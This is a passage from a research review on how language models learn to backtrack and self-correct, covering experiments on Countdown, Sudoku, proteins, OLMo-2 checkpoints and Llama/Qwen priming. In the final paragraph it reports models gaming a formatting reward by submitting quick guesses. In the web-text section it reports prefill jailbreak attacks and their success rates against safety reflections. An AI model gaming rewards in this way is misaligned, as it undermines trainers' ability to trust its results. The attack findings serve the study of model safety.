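*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* tests whether learning to backtrack is worth the extra computation, using models of 3 to 144 million parameters trained from scratch on either Countdown or hard Sudoku puzzles. The backtracking models learned from the full records of a search program that tried options in turn and backed out of dead ends. The direct models learned from only the correct paths in those records. The program solved 98% of the Sudoku puzzles and 57% of the 500,000 Countdown puzzles, so the direct models for Countdown trained on only the 285,000 it solved.

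In the tests, a backtracking model wrote one long answer of up to 4,096 tokens. A direct model used the same computation to write many short answers, and the researchers counted a puzzle as solved if any was right. The direct models did better on Countdown, but the backtracking models did better on Sudoku.

On Countdown, the backtracking models copied the program's search, including its inefficiencies. The number of dead ends they visited on a puzzle correlated with the number the program visited, and larger models did no better, apparently because the program's success rate limited theirs. The search records were also longer than necessary. A new model trained on records that left out one intermediate step of the search solved 124 of 200 test puzzles, compared with 102 for the original. It seems to have computed the missing step internally.

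Depth probably explains much of the difference between the games. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes only three operations, so a model loses little work by starting over. It loses much more on a hard Sudoku, which has about 60 empty cells. The researchers tested this explanation by chaining two Countdown puzzles together, which shrank the direct models' lead and sometimes reversed it. Filling in ten more Sudoku cells reduced the backtracking model's lead at 38 million parameters, though the results at 17 million were less clear.

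The scoring favours direct models by assuming that the right answer can be picked out from many attempts, which is easy in Countdown but not in most uses of a language model. When the researchers instead scored the direct model on its most common answer, it did about as well as with a single attempt. The Countdown result is therefore no reason to avoid backtracking where answers are hard to check.

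### What reinforcement learning did to each model

Ye and colleagues ran no reinforcement learning, so their work doesn't show whether a model trained on clean text would learn to retry if it were rewarded for right answers. The Countdown experiments come closer to testing this, because the researchers trained both kinds of Countdown model further with GRPO, on the same puzzles as before.

The backtracking model had learned to search from imperfect examples, and reinforcement learning improved its results at every token budget. With 4,096 tokens, it then solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles, compared with 57% for the search program. The set of puzzles it solved within a given number of mistakes also became less similar to the program's.

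The direct model improved until it solved a little over 40% of the puzzles on its first attempt. It could already solve most of these at least once in 64 attempts. Its answers also became less varied, so further attempts added little. The paper does not report that the model began to backtrack.

This direct model is close to the case where the imitation and discovery accounts make different predictions. Its reinforcement learning run fit the imitation account, since accuracy rose and the method stayed the same. But the test is weak because the model was tiny, was trained on only one game, and had a training context of 512 tokens, an eighth of the backtracking model's. Because its training data contained only finished Countdown solutions, it also lacked most of the behaviors, such as checking a result or pointing out a contradiction, that a larger model might combine into self-correction.

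### Reflection in protein models

Protein sequences offer a clean test because their alphabet has no way to express doubt. In *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read the amino acids of a peptide, a short protein, from mass-spectrometry measurements. They added a reflection token to the 20 amino acids. During training, a program inserted a wrong amino acid at a random position, followed by the reflection token and the right amino acid. Some of the wrong amino acids came from later in the same sequence, much like the fake mistakes in iGSM. The training objective excluded the wrong amino acids.

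A model trained on these corrections only during fine-tuning never used the reflection token in the tests. A model pretrained with errors in 60% of sequences used it in 2.3% of its answers, and one pretrained with errors in 90% used it in 4.5%. This appears to support the claim by Ye and colleagues that corrections have to come early in training.

However, the corrections were poor. In the 90% model, only 12.7% of reflections fixed an error, while 67.8% repeated the same amino acid. The remaining fifth changed the amino acid but did not fix the error. When the researchers inserted the reflection token by hand right after an error in each of ten sequences, the model corrected two. Marking the error's location did not help this model much, whereas a perfect error detector did help the iGSM model.

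The share of human peptide sequences that the model got entirely right still rose from 43.3% to 56.3%. Self-correction can explain very little of this increase. If each answer with a reflection contains only one, about 0.6% of answers include a successful correction (4.5% × 12.7%). Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the increase to reduced overfitting, since the inserted errors change from batch to batch and make the training sequences harder to memorize. A rise in accuracy after training on corrected mistakes is therefore not evidence that a model corrects its mistakes, and the same caution applies to iGSM.

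### Safety labels in web text

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, applied the idea to ordinary web pages instead of synthetic problems. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. After every passage of up to 100 words, they inserted a short reflection that gave a small classifier's verdict on whether the passage was safe or unsafe. After an unsafe verdict, they added the end-of-document marker to teach the model to stop there.

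When the base models were given harmful requests as text to continue, 9.89% of the attacks succeeded against the model trained without reflections. The rate fell to 2.92% with reflections, and to 1.01% when each reflection also contained a brief hint about what came next. Before any fine-tuning, the model had learned to monitor its output and stop, from text that was mostly about other things. It doesn't go back and replace the unsafe passage with a better one.

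The habit did not survive later training that lacked it. Li and colleagues tried an attack in which the attacker writes the first few characters of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. They compared models with and without reflections at each stage:

| Reflections in pretraining | Reflections in fine-tuning | Unsafe answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.24 |
| Yes | No | 65.45 |
| No | Yes | 17.68 |
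| Yes | Yes | 7.47 |

Pretraining on reflections alone gave no protection after ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on reflections alone produced most of the improvement, nearly the reverse of the result with proteins, possibly because these reflections come at regular intervals. A model can learn from relatively few examples to pause every 100 words or so and give a verdict, whereas the protein model had to recognize by itself when to reflect. Pretraining did make the reflections last longer when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmful answers. Reflections learned only in fine-tuning disappeared quickly. But even with reflections in both stages, 79.5% of attacks succeeded when the developer controlled neither the fine-tuning data nor the prompt format.

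Larger models may depend less on having reflections in their pretraining data. Across models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, those trained on reflections only during fine-tuning improved quickly with size at classifying text as safe or unsafe, but they still did worse than models whose pretraining data included reflections.

### How much exposure reinforcement learning needs

None of these experiments measures how many examples of corrected mistakes pretraining text must contain before reinforcement learning can build on them. The nearest figure is for a different skill. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of synthetic arithmetic problems. Almost all the problems used one kind of story and ranged from easy to hard. A second kind of story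 appeared only in the simplest problems, and they varied how often. They then trained the models with GRPO on an equal mixture of both kinds at every level of difficulty.

Reinforcement learning did not extend the harder reasoning to the second kind of story when such stories made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining text. At 1%, it did, even on problems with 20 operations, although the model had seen only two-operation examples of that kind. The test was lenient, because a problem counted as solved if any of 128 attempts was right, but the model trained with 0.1% still failed it.

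This supports the view that reinforcement learning needs relevant examples in the pretraining text, and that these can be simpler than the skill the model eventually learns. By analogy, a model might need only short, easy corrections in its pretraining text to learn longer ones through reinforcement learning. The 1% figure probably won't carry over to self-correction, because the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the examples' share of the text from the effect of their number. DeepSeek-V3-Base was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 14.8 billion tokens, more than the entire pretraining text of these small models. If the number of examples matters rather than their share, a large corpus could contain enough corrections even if they are very rare.

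## Tests of self-correction in base models before reinforcement learning

If ordinary text contains enough corrected mistakes for a model to learn from, base models should already show some self-correction. Researchers need to measure how much they show anyway, because they can't credit reinforcement learning with a behavior unless they know how common it was beforehand. Kou and colleagues point out that one report of self-verification emerging in zero-RL, at the trillion-parameter scale, doesn't say how often the base model produced revision markers.

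### Wrong reasoning in the prompt

In April 2025, Shah, Rushton and colleagues at the company Essential AI published a large test of this kind, *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*. They examined 40 checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of OLMo-2, a family of open models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The earliest checkpoint had been trained on 38 billion tokens and the latest on about 6 trillion. All 40 came from the main pretraining stage, before mid-training, which is the stage where OLMo-3 was trained on reasoning traces.

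Each prompt contains a question, wrong reasoning and the word "Wait,". The model continues from there, and the researchers check its final answer. In one example, a man buys a $400 radiator at 80% off and pays a mechanic $150 to install it. The reasoning in the prompt includes both correct costs but gives the total as $80. A 7-billion-parameter checkpoint continued "80 is not the answer. What did I do wrong?" and added the $150 to get $230.

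The questions come from six sets. Two are GSM8K and GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned-up version of it. Two come from CruxEval, in which the model predicts either the input or the output of a short Python function. The others are BIG-Bench Hard, a mixture of reasoning tasks, and TriviaQA. For GSM8K, another model, DeepSeek-V3, turned each solution into a program, altered or removed a step, and turned the result back into prose. TriviaQA has no reasoning to corrupt, so the prompt includes a misleading passage and a wrong answer.

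Shah and colleagues also tested each checkpoint on its own errors by feeding back its wrong answers, again followed by "Wait,". To compare checkpoints on the same questions, they kept only those that every checkpoint of a given size had failed. This left between 41 and 988 questions per task and model size.

"Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training" calls a model's response to planted errors "situational reflection" and its response to its own errors "self-reflection". For a base model, the difference is smaller than these names suggest, because the model receives one continuous text with nothing to mark which parts it wrote. Its own errors are harder to fix mainly because they occur on questions it can't answer.

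A second distinction is between explicit and implicit reflection. In explicit reflection, the response identifies a mistake and addresses it. Any right answer that doesn't identify a mistake counts as implicit reflection. DeepSeek-V3 judged which responses contained explicit reflection. Human annotators agreed with at least 95% of the cases it flagged, but it missed between 24% and 39% of the cases they found.

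Counting both kinds of correction, the model corrected at least one planted error in 231 of the 240 pairs of checkpoint and task, and at least one of its own errors in 154. The paper describes the second figure as 64.2% of "task attempts", but it is a share of pairs, not the share of wrong answers that a typical checkpoint corrected.

The table shows how many of the 40 checkpoints fixed at least one error. It also shows correlations with the logarithm of pretraining compute, the amount of calculation used to train a checkpoint.

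| Task | Fixed a planted error | Fixed an own error | Accuracy on planted errors vs compute | Accuracy on own errors vs compute | Explicit reflection on own errors vs compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40 | 35 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| CruxEval, input | 31 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CruxEval, output | 40 | 22 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| GSM8K | 40 | 28 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K-Platinum | 40 | 26 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
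| TriviaQA | 40 | 22 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.73 |

### Whether a right answer means reflection

Fixing at least one error is an easy test to pass. The planted GSM8K set has 9,070 prompts, so a model that reached the right answer once in a thousand tries would almost certainly pass. The 13-billion-parameter checkpoints had 129 of their own GSM8K errors to fix, and a 1% chance of fixing each would give about a 73% chance of fixing at least one.

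The definition is also generous, because it counts every right answer after wrong reasoning as reflection. A model could instead ignore the reasoning and solve the problem from scratch, or guess. Seven of the 27 subtasks in BIG-Bench Hard have only two options, so on those a model can be right just by rejecting the planted wrong answer.

Some of the successes are accidents. One problem asks how much water remains after someone mixes two drinks and spills a liter of one of them. A checkpoint subtracted a liter of water instead of a liter of the drink and got 14.67. After "Wait," it wrote that 14.67 is not a whole number and rounded up to 15, which happens to be right.

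A model can also fix some errors just by trying again. If it solves a problem 30% of the time, then starting over after a failure should work about 30% of the time, whether or not the model has found its mistake. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that when a model is prompted to revise its answer to an objective question without new information, the revision behaves like a second attempt. Shah and colleagues did not test how often the checkpoint succeeds by simply trying again, so readers can't tell from their accuracy figures whether it corrected its errors or just made another attempt.

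There is some reason to doubt that the models simply ignored the planted reasoning. If they had, right answers that don't mention a mistake should also become more common with training. On GSM8K, the rate of these answers had a correlation of only 0.01 with compute, compared with 0.86 for right answers that explicitly acknowledged an error. The pattern was similar for code and BIG-Bench Hard. TriviaQA was the exception, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.70, probably because a model can recall a fact without examining the planted reasoning.

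This is good evidence that the improvement comes from responses that acknowledge an error, but weaker evidence that the acknowledgement causes the improvement. An objection is the most natural way to continue after "Wait,", so if a checkpoint has become better at mathematics, the gains will tend to appear in answers that begin with an objection.

The results on the models' own errors are another reason for caution. With more pretraining, the checkpoints more consistently wrote that they had been wrong, but their accuracy rose less consistently. Shah and colleagues suggest that models learn to reflect before they learn to correct. Some of the reflection is also mistaken. Given planted reasoning that miscounted vegetables, a 32-billion-parameter checkpoint wrote "I forgot the onion! That makes 11 vegetables." The reasoning had included the onion. Its mistake was to count three cabbages as one,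 and the right answer was 12.

Every prompt in the study contains an error, so it has no error-free versions, like those Kou and colleagues use, to show whether a model would also object to correct text.

### What the word "Wait" contributes

To find out how much the prompt matters, Shah and colleagues repeated the GSM8K-Platinum test with two other endings. One had no trigger at all, and the other was "Wait, I made a mistake". Even without a trigger, later checkpoints overcame more of the planted errors. Accuracy was highest when the prompt admitted the mistake, and "Wait," alone fell in between. If e is the share of responses to "Wait," that contain explicit reflection, a simple formula fits the results:

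> accuracy with "Wait," = e × (accuracy with "Wait, I made a mistake") + (1 − e) × (accuracy through implicit reflection with no trigger)

Suppose a checkpoint reflects explicitly in 40% of its responses, and its accuracy is 50% in those responses and 10% in the rest. The formula then gives an overall accuracy of 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%. When a checkpoint objects on its own after "Wait," it does about as well as it would if the prompt had already admitted the mistake. But it doesn't object reliably, much like the iGSM models, whose accuracy rose substantially with a perfect error detector.

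Without a cue, the checkpoints tend to carry the error forward. Shah and colleagues compared the probabilities each checkpoint assigned to the right and wrong final answers after the planted reasoning. The wrong answer, which follows from the reasoning, was generally more probable. The gap narrowed during pretraining and nearly closed at some checkpoints with 32 billion parameters, but it did not reverse.

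*Self-Correction Bench*, which the independent researcher Ken Tsui first released in July 2025, tests whether it matters who appears to have made the error. Its 14 main models are chat models, not base models, so their input marks which text comes from the user and which from the model. Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. The errors ranged from "1 + 1 = 3" to genuine mistakes that language models had made in mathematical solutions. The blind spot is

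> 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply ÷ accuracy when it is in the user's message)

Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5%, which means that a model that recovers from 60% of the user's errors would recover from only 21.3% of its own. Appending "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no training. It raised DeepSeek-V3-0324's accuracy from 56.7% to 90.2%, close to the 90.8% of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528.

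To trace the blind spot to training data, Tsui counted seven markers, including "wait", "but", "however" and "hold on", in several public datasets. In five ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the median response had none and the 95th-percentile response had only one. The median was 30 in Mixture-of-Thoughts and 170 in OpenThoughts3, two collections of reasoning traces. Reasoning traces are longer, which must explain part of the difference, but at least half of the ordinary examples never show a writer changing course with any of these words.

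These results fit two explanations for the blind spot. Pretraining may teach a model to correct errors, after which fine-tuning on polished answers teaches it not to do so in its own replies. Or the model may never have had the habit, and fine-tuning may have taught it only to correct users. Testing only chat models can't distinguish between these explanations. Tsui found that "Wait" barely moves a model's internal state towards the one it has when a user makes the error. He suggests that the word works through a different mechanism, probably an association from pretraining between such words and reconsideration.

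The large effect of "Wait" partly reflects the choice of test. *Self-Correction Bench* adds the word only after known errors, so it cannot turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) appended "wait" to ordinary answers on MATH-500, both right and wrong. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 44.8% to 46.0%, which is within the margin of error, while the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, fell from 44.0% to 40.1%.

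Planted errors are also easier to fix than natural ones. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, though some of the rest may be beyond the models' abilities. Most of the 64.5% blind spot may therefore involve errors that a model would seldom make by itself.

### Reflection without a cue

Self-correction in base models is harder to find when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Liu and colleagues gave 500 questions from the MATH dataset to six base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama and DeepSeek families and found reflection in nearly all of them. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for R1-Zero, was the least inclined of the six to answer a question given on its own, as one would expect of a model trained only to continue text. With DeepSeek's original prompt, it still produced what they call a "decent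 amount" of reflection.

In one response about Pascal's triangle, DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows. The stage direction suggests that the model was drawing on informal writing or dialogue. Liu and colleagues' word list would have missed this passage.

Different model families also used different words. Qwen2.5 models often wrote "double-check" and "re-evaluate", Llama models tended to write "think again", and DeepSeek models never wrote "re-evaluate". Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences in pretraining data, which seems likely, since none of the models was trained with reinforcement learning for this study.

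The study makes reflection look more common than it was in individual responses, because Liu and colleagues drew eight responses per question and marked the question as reflective if any of them qualified. If 5% of responses contain reflection, about 34% of questions will be marked as reflective. They also counted reflection whether or not it corrected an error.

R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but its reflective responses were not reliably more accurate. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared those with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. The comparison is between responses to the same question, but, as with "Let's recheck" in OLMo2-1B, the model may reflect mainly in attempts that are already going badly. Liu and colleagues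 also note that reflection might help a model explore during training.

Zhu and colleagues measured how often a much smaller model reflects without being prompted to. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B did so in about 0.6% of its responses, or three out of 500. The example they print is a problem about a sequence whose 13th term is 2016. The model writes a numbered step that begins "Reconsider the relationship" and eventually gives 2 as the first term. The right answer is 504, so the model reflected but did not correct itself.

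Zhu and colleagues then gave the same model the opening of a solution by a distilled reasoning model, cut off just before the reasoning model wrote "wait". Qwen2.5-1.5B now reflected in 18.6% of cases. They conclude that it had a hidden capacity for reflection, but the style of the openings could also explain the change. The openings are chatty, with phrases such as "Okay, so I need to", and a model that has learned to match its context will write "wait" more often in such text. Cutting the same solutions at points where the reasoning model did not write "wait" would show whether the base model was responding to a problem in the reasoning or only to the tone.

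### Evidence from inside the network

A base model might detect an error without mentioning it in its text. Researchers look for this in the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. They average the activations just before the model reflects, then subtract the average of the activations elsewhere to get a direction. Steering means shifting the activations along such a direction while the model writes.

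Zhu and colleagues compared activations at tokens just before "wait" with activations at the same kinds of token, such as full stops, where no reflection followed. The two groups were clearly separate even in the base model. Steering Qwen2.5-7B towards reflection raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 44.8% to 56.8%, a much bigger gain than inserting "wait" produced.

That gain is hard to attribute to self-correction. The steered responses were twice as long, and Zhu and colleagues do not report how many contained a repaired mistake. Accuracy in this model family is also very sensitive to factors unrelated to reflection. Liu and colleagues found that the related Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 0.0% on MATH-500 with one prompt format and 69.0% with no format.

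In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning traces. They ran both models over the same traces and computed a direction from each model's activations at tokens about 8 to 13 places before backtracking. The two directions were similar. Adding the base model's direction to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, about as often as adding its own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack.

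Ward and colleagues infer that the base model already represents something relevant to backtracking, and that fine-tuning connects it to the behavior. They don't know what it represents. The direction they tested does not simply raise the probability of "wait", and it is active in much of the text, including places where no backtracking follows. Random noise also made the fine-tuned model write "Wait" more often, though less so than the direction did. They tested only one pair of models, but the result suggests that a base model can represent something used in backtracking without backtracking itself.

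Fine-tuning on traces and reinforcement learning may differ in how much they add. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared nine reasoning models with their base models. For each pair they built a hybrid, in which the base model writes the text and the reasoning model also predicts each next token. Where the predictions differ, a classifier identifies what the reasoning model is doing, such as checking a result, and the program steers the base model towards the same kind of step. There are only 5 to 15 kinds of step, so the steering can't simply dictate an answer.

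For four models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model while steering only about 5% to 12% of tokens. For four models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces, they recovered 11% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, whereas fine-tuning on traces adds new skills.

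This supports the imitation account for the models tested, but all four reinforcement learning runs began from Qwen2.5 base models. The 76% also covers every kind of reasoning step, so it doesn't isolate self-correction. The hybrid relies heavily on a stronger model to determine exactly where it changes course. Like the "Wait," test, steering tests what a base model can do when it doesn't have to choose that point itself.

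### Being able to correct and doing so

To correct an error, a base model must first reconsider it and then repair it. A prompt that ends in "Wait," almost always makes the model reconsider, so the test mostly measures how often the model can then repair the error. Suppose a model reconsiders only 1% of its errors and repairs 30% of those. It will fix about 30% of its errors in a test with "Wait," and 0.3% in a test without it. The studies above can therefore find that a model is able to correct its errors even if it almost never does so without the prompt.

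Reinforcement learning normally starts from the unprompted rate, because nobody inserts "Wait," into the rollouts. In the growth formula for rare behaviors, this rate is p, and the chance of repair affects D, the gain in success rate. Tests on planted errors tend to overstate D because they exclude correct answers, which an unnecessary "wait" can turn into wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues' results with ordinary answers suggest that D may be close to zero for some models at the start of training and negative for others.

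Even a low unprompted rate of reflection may give training enough to work with. At a constant rate of 0.6%, about 1,500 of 250,000 rollouts would contain reflection, and a group of 16 rollouts would have about a 9% chance of including at least one of them. So although Qwen2.5-1.5B shows almost no reflection, it is a poor test of the discovery account. A better test would use a base model with a much lower rate, on problems where reconsidering would help.

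## Qwen, Llama and the effect of adding reflective examples

Countdown is a good test of the discovery account because a player who misses the target can try another combination. Two months after DeepSeek released R1-Zero, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used the game in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* to compare two base models of about the same size. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B already checked and revised its attempts, while Meta's Llama-3.2-3B hardly ever did. They trained both models with the same reinforcement learning, then changed Llama's training data to see whether that would close the gap.

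### The same training with different results

Gandhi and colleagues chose Countdown because success depends more on searching well than on knowing mathematics, so differences in what the models know should matter less. Half of the puzzles had three numbers and half had four. In the paper's example, the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32. One solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32.

Each model trained with PPO for 250 steps, sampling four rollouts of up to 1,024 tokens per puzzle. A right answer earned a reward of 1, and correct formatting earned a bonus of 0.1. With 256 puzzles per step, each run produced about 256,000 rollouts.

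Qwen and Llama started with similarly low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai et al., 2026) later reported about 58% for the same Qwen model after 250 steps of PPO training on Countdown.

Qwen's style changed again later in training. At first it checked its attempts in words, as in "8\*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it wrote one attempt after another until one worked, without commenting on the failures. Kim and colleagues similarly found that changes of approach became less common after about step 160. Explicit reflection may therefore help a model mainly while it is learning, and a count taken only at the end of training could miss it.

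### Counting four behaviours

Gandhi and colleagues looked for an explanation in four behaviours. On the puzzle above, they might look like this:

| Behaviour | Meaning | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Comparing a result with the target | "30 + 4 − 3 is 31, not 32." |
| Backtracking | Giving up an approach for another | "Multiplying by 25 overshoots, so I'll drop that." |
| Subgoal setting | Breaking the problem into smaller steps | "First I'll make 8 from 25, 30 and 3." |
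| Backward chaining | Working back from the target | "32 is 8 × 4, so I need an 8." |

Verification and backtracking are forms of reflection, while the other two are forms of planning. The study is mostly about search, since self-correction in the strict sense isn't on the list and a model can backtrack without it. The study is still relevant to self-correction because backtracking and self-correction both require the model to reject something it has already written.

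GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, counted how often each behaviour occurred in a response. Kim and colleagues gave the same instructions to a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, and compared its counts with a person's on 80 responses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two sets of counts scored 0.98 for verification and 0.92 for backtracking, but only 0.56 for subgoal setting and 0.58 for backward chaining. The instructions therefore seem to work well for verification and backtracking, the two reflective behaviours, although GPT-4o-mini may apply them less accurately than Gemini-2.5-Pro did.

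Other researchers have adopted the scheme, sometimes with changes. *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the same four behaviours to compare training prompts. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) tracks "enumeration" instead of backward chaining, and reports each behaviour as a share of all behaviours detected. Figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

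Before reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B showed all four behaviours much more often than Llama-3.2-3B. It also showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which has over 20 times as many parameters. The larger Llama generally showed them more often than the smaller one, but it still rarely backtracked. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the difference between the families.

During training, verification and backtracking became more common in Qwen as its accuracy rose, while Llama showed little of either throughout. This fits the imitation account, since rewarding correct answers did not bring out these behaviours in Llama in about 256,000 rollouts. But Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, and any of these could have caused both the lack of reflection and the lower score. To separate these possibilities, Gandhi and colleagues added the behaviours to Llama and repeated the training.

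### Priming Llama with worked examples

Gandhi and colleagues added the behaviours by priming, which means fine-tuning the model briefly on examples before reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples by attempting 1,200 puzzles for each dataset, under instructions to use only certain behaviours. One dataset allowed only backtracking, three paired backtracking with verification, subgoal setting or backward chaining, and a fifth allowed all four. The models trained five times over on 1,000 examples from a dataset, and the researchers kept the other 200 for evaluation.

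After this priming, Llama improved substantially under reinforcement learning and matched or exceeded the unprimed Qwen. Qwen benefited from priming too. If Llama had lacked examples, as the imitation account holds, a thousand were enough to make a large difference on this puzzle.

Reinforcement learning then strengthened backtracking and verification in the Llama model primed with all four behaviours, while subgoal setting and backward chaining faded. But each of these two persisted in models that had learned only it and backtracking. So they apparently had some use, and may have faded in the first model because verification worked better.

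All five datasets include backtracking, so they provide limited evidence about its effect. Gandhi and colleagues call it especially important, but they did not prime a model with verification alone or planning alone, either of which might have worked as well.

The small number of examples is surprising because, in the iGSM experiments, Ye and colleagues needed about as much training as the original pretraining to teach an already pretrained model to retry. Unlike the iGSM models, the Countdown models were then trained with reinforcement learning. Errors are also easier to spot in Countdown because the prompt states the target.

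### What the controls rule out

Priming also teaches a model to write longer responses, which could itself explain the gain. To test this, Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama with two sets of examples without reasoning. One set left the space for reasoning empty, and the other filled it with placeholder tokens to the same length as the examples with all four behaviours. After reinforcement learning, both versions of Llama reached only about 30% to 35%, roughly the same as without priming.

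Extra length alone was therefore not enough. But these controls are harsh, because they train the model to leave out its reasoning. When Gandhi and colleagues primed Qwen with empty reasoning, it stopped using the behaviours it had used before. A fairer control would contain ordinary reasoning with little or no reflection.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct solutions to the same problems, written either as monologues by a single reasoner or as discussions between several characters. Qwen-2.5-32B wrote the dialogues. After 150 steps of reinforcement learning on Countdown, Llama-3.2-3B reached 40% accuracy with the dialogues and about 18% with the monologues. Qwen-2.5-3B also learned faster with dialogues at first, reaching 38% after 40 steps compared with 28%, but Qwen without either kind of fine-tuning eventually caught up with the dialogue version.

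This makes it unlikely that just any correct worked reasoning would have helped Llama as much. But it doesn't show that reflection caused the improvement, because a dialogue also contains questions, answers and changes of viewpoint. Priming the model with a monologue that sometimes backtracks would show whether the improvement depends on dialogue.

Gandhi and colleagues also tested whether the examples had to be correct. They made a version of the all-behaviours dataset that contained only wrong solutions. After reinforcement learning, Llama did as well with this version as with correct solutions, so it had not simply learned good answers from Claude.

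The wrong solutions may still have taught the model a lot about the puzzle. Only the final answer has to be wrong, so a failed solution can contain many correct calculations and comparisons, such as "30 + 4 − 3 is 31, not 32". It shows the model how to write a legal expression, calculate its value and try another if the value doesn't match the target.

### Reflective behaviours in mathematical web text

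The priming examples were all about Countdown, and no developer could write examples for every task. Gandhi and colleagues therefore asked whether more general text would work. They used Qwen-2.5-32B to count the four behaviours in 200,000 random documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web pages. Backtracking and verification were infrequent, even in mathematical text.

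This is some support, though only indirect, for Ye and colleagues' conjecture that published text contains few corrected mistakes. Neither behaviour requires a mistake, and even rare examples can add up in a large corpus.

Gandhi and colleagues then used Qwen-2.5-32B to sort OpenWebMath documents into two sets, one that showed the behaviours and one that showed very little of them. The same model rewrote every document as a question, a first-person train of thought and an answer, which produced two datasets of 8.3 million tokens each. They trained one copy of Llama-3.2-3B on each dataset, then gave both copies the same reinforcement learning on Countdown.

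The copy trained on the enriched set did about as well as Qwen and kept using the behaviours throughout reinforcement learning. The other copy improved only a little and behaved much like the original Llama. Both had trained on the same amount of mathematical text in the same format, so neither amount nor format explains the difference. This is stronger evidence than the Countdown priming that a model's earlier training text matters, because the model had to apply habits learned from general mathematics to a puzzle.

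### How far this resembles pretraining

Gandhi and colleagues write in the main text that the rewriting preserved the presence or absence of the behaviours in each document. But according to their appendix, they told the rewriting model, Qwen-2.5-32B, to include the behaviours in the enriched set and gave no such instruction for the other set. Some of the reflection that Llama learned from may therefore have come from Qwen and not from the original web pages.

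Because Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote the documents, Llama may have caught up with Qwen by learning Qwen's habits. The control set is partial evidence against this, since Qwen-2.5-32B also rewrote that set and training on it helped little. Claude's examples also worked, so the text doesn't have to come from a Qwen model. But Claude and Qwen-2.5-32B are both much more capable than the Llama model trained on their text, so the experiment doesn't show whether unedited human backtracking would have the same effect. Training a third copy of Llama on the selected documents without rewriting them could test this.

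The researchers call this step continued pretraining, but the code Gandhi released under the username kanishkg implements it as supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers. The code's instructions recommend changing the prompt and processing more documents to prepare a model for a wider range of tasks. The dataset is very small for continued pretraining. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes continued pretraining of the same Llama model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, more than 6,000 times as much.

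Training on only 8.3 million tokens had a large effect, which suggests that Llama already had most of the abilities it needed and learned when to use them. For example, it could subtract and compare numbers before this training. The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary pretraining, where reflective passages are spread thinly, because the enriched set concentrated them and came right before reinforcement learning.

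General mathematical training may also improve results. Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems barely improved the plain Llama-3.2-3B. It helped much more after they had pretrained the model further on FineMath and then on question-and-answer text from NuminaMath-1.5, a collection of mathematics problems with solutions. They did not choose the text for examples of reflection, and they attribute the gain to mathematical knowledge.

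This does not contradict the Countdown result, because the two tasks require different things. A model that has learned too little algebra will fail however often it revises its answers, and 8.3 million tokens of ordinary mathematics are probably too few for it to learn much from. Llama models can do badly under reinforcement learning for several reasons besides a lack of reflection, including missing knowledge.

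### Formatting and repeated guessing

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) offers a different explanation for Llama's failure on Countdown. The researchers trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO, giving 0.1 points for correct formatting and 0.9 for a correct answer. The smaller models often learned the formatting first, then stopped reasoning and submitted a quick guess, which earned 0.1 points almost every time.

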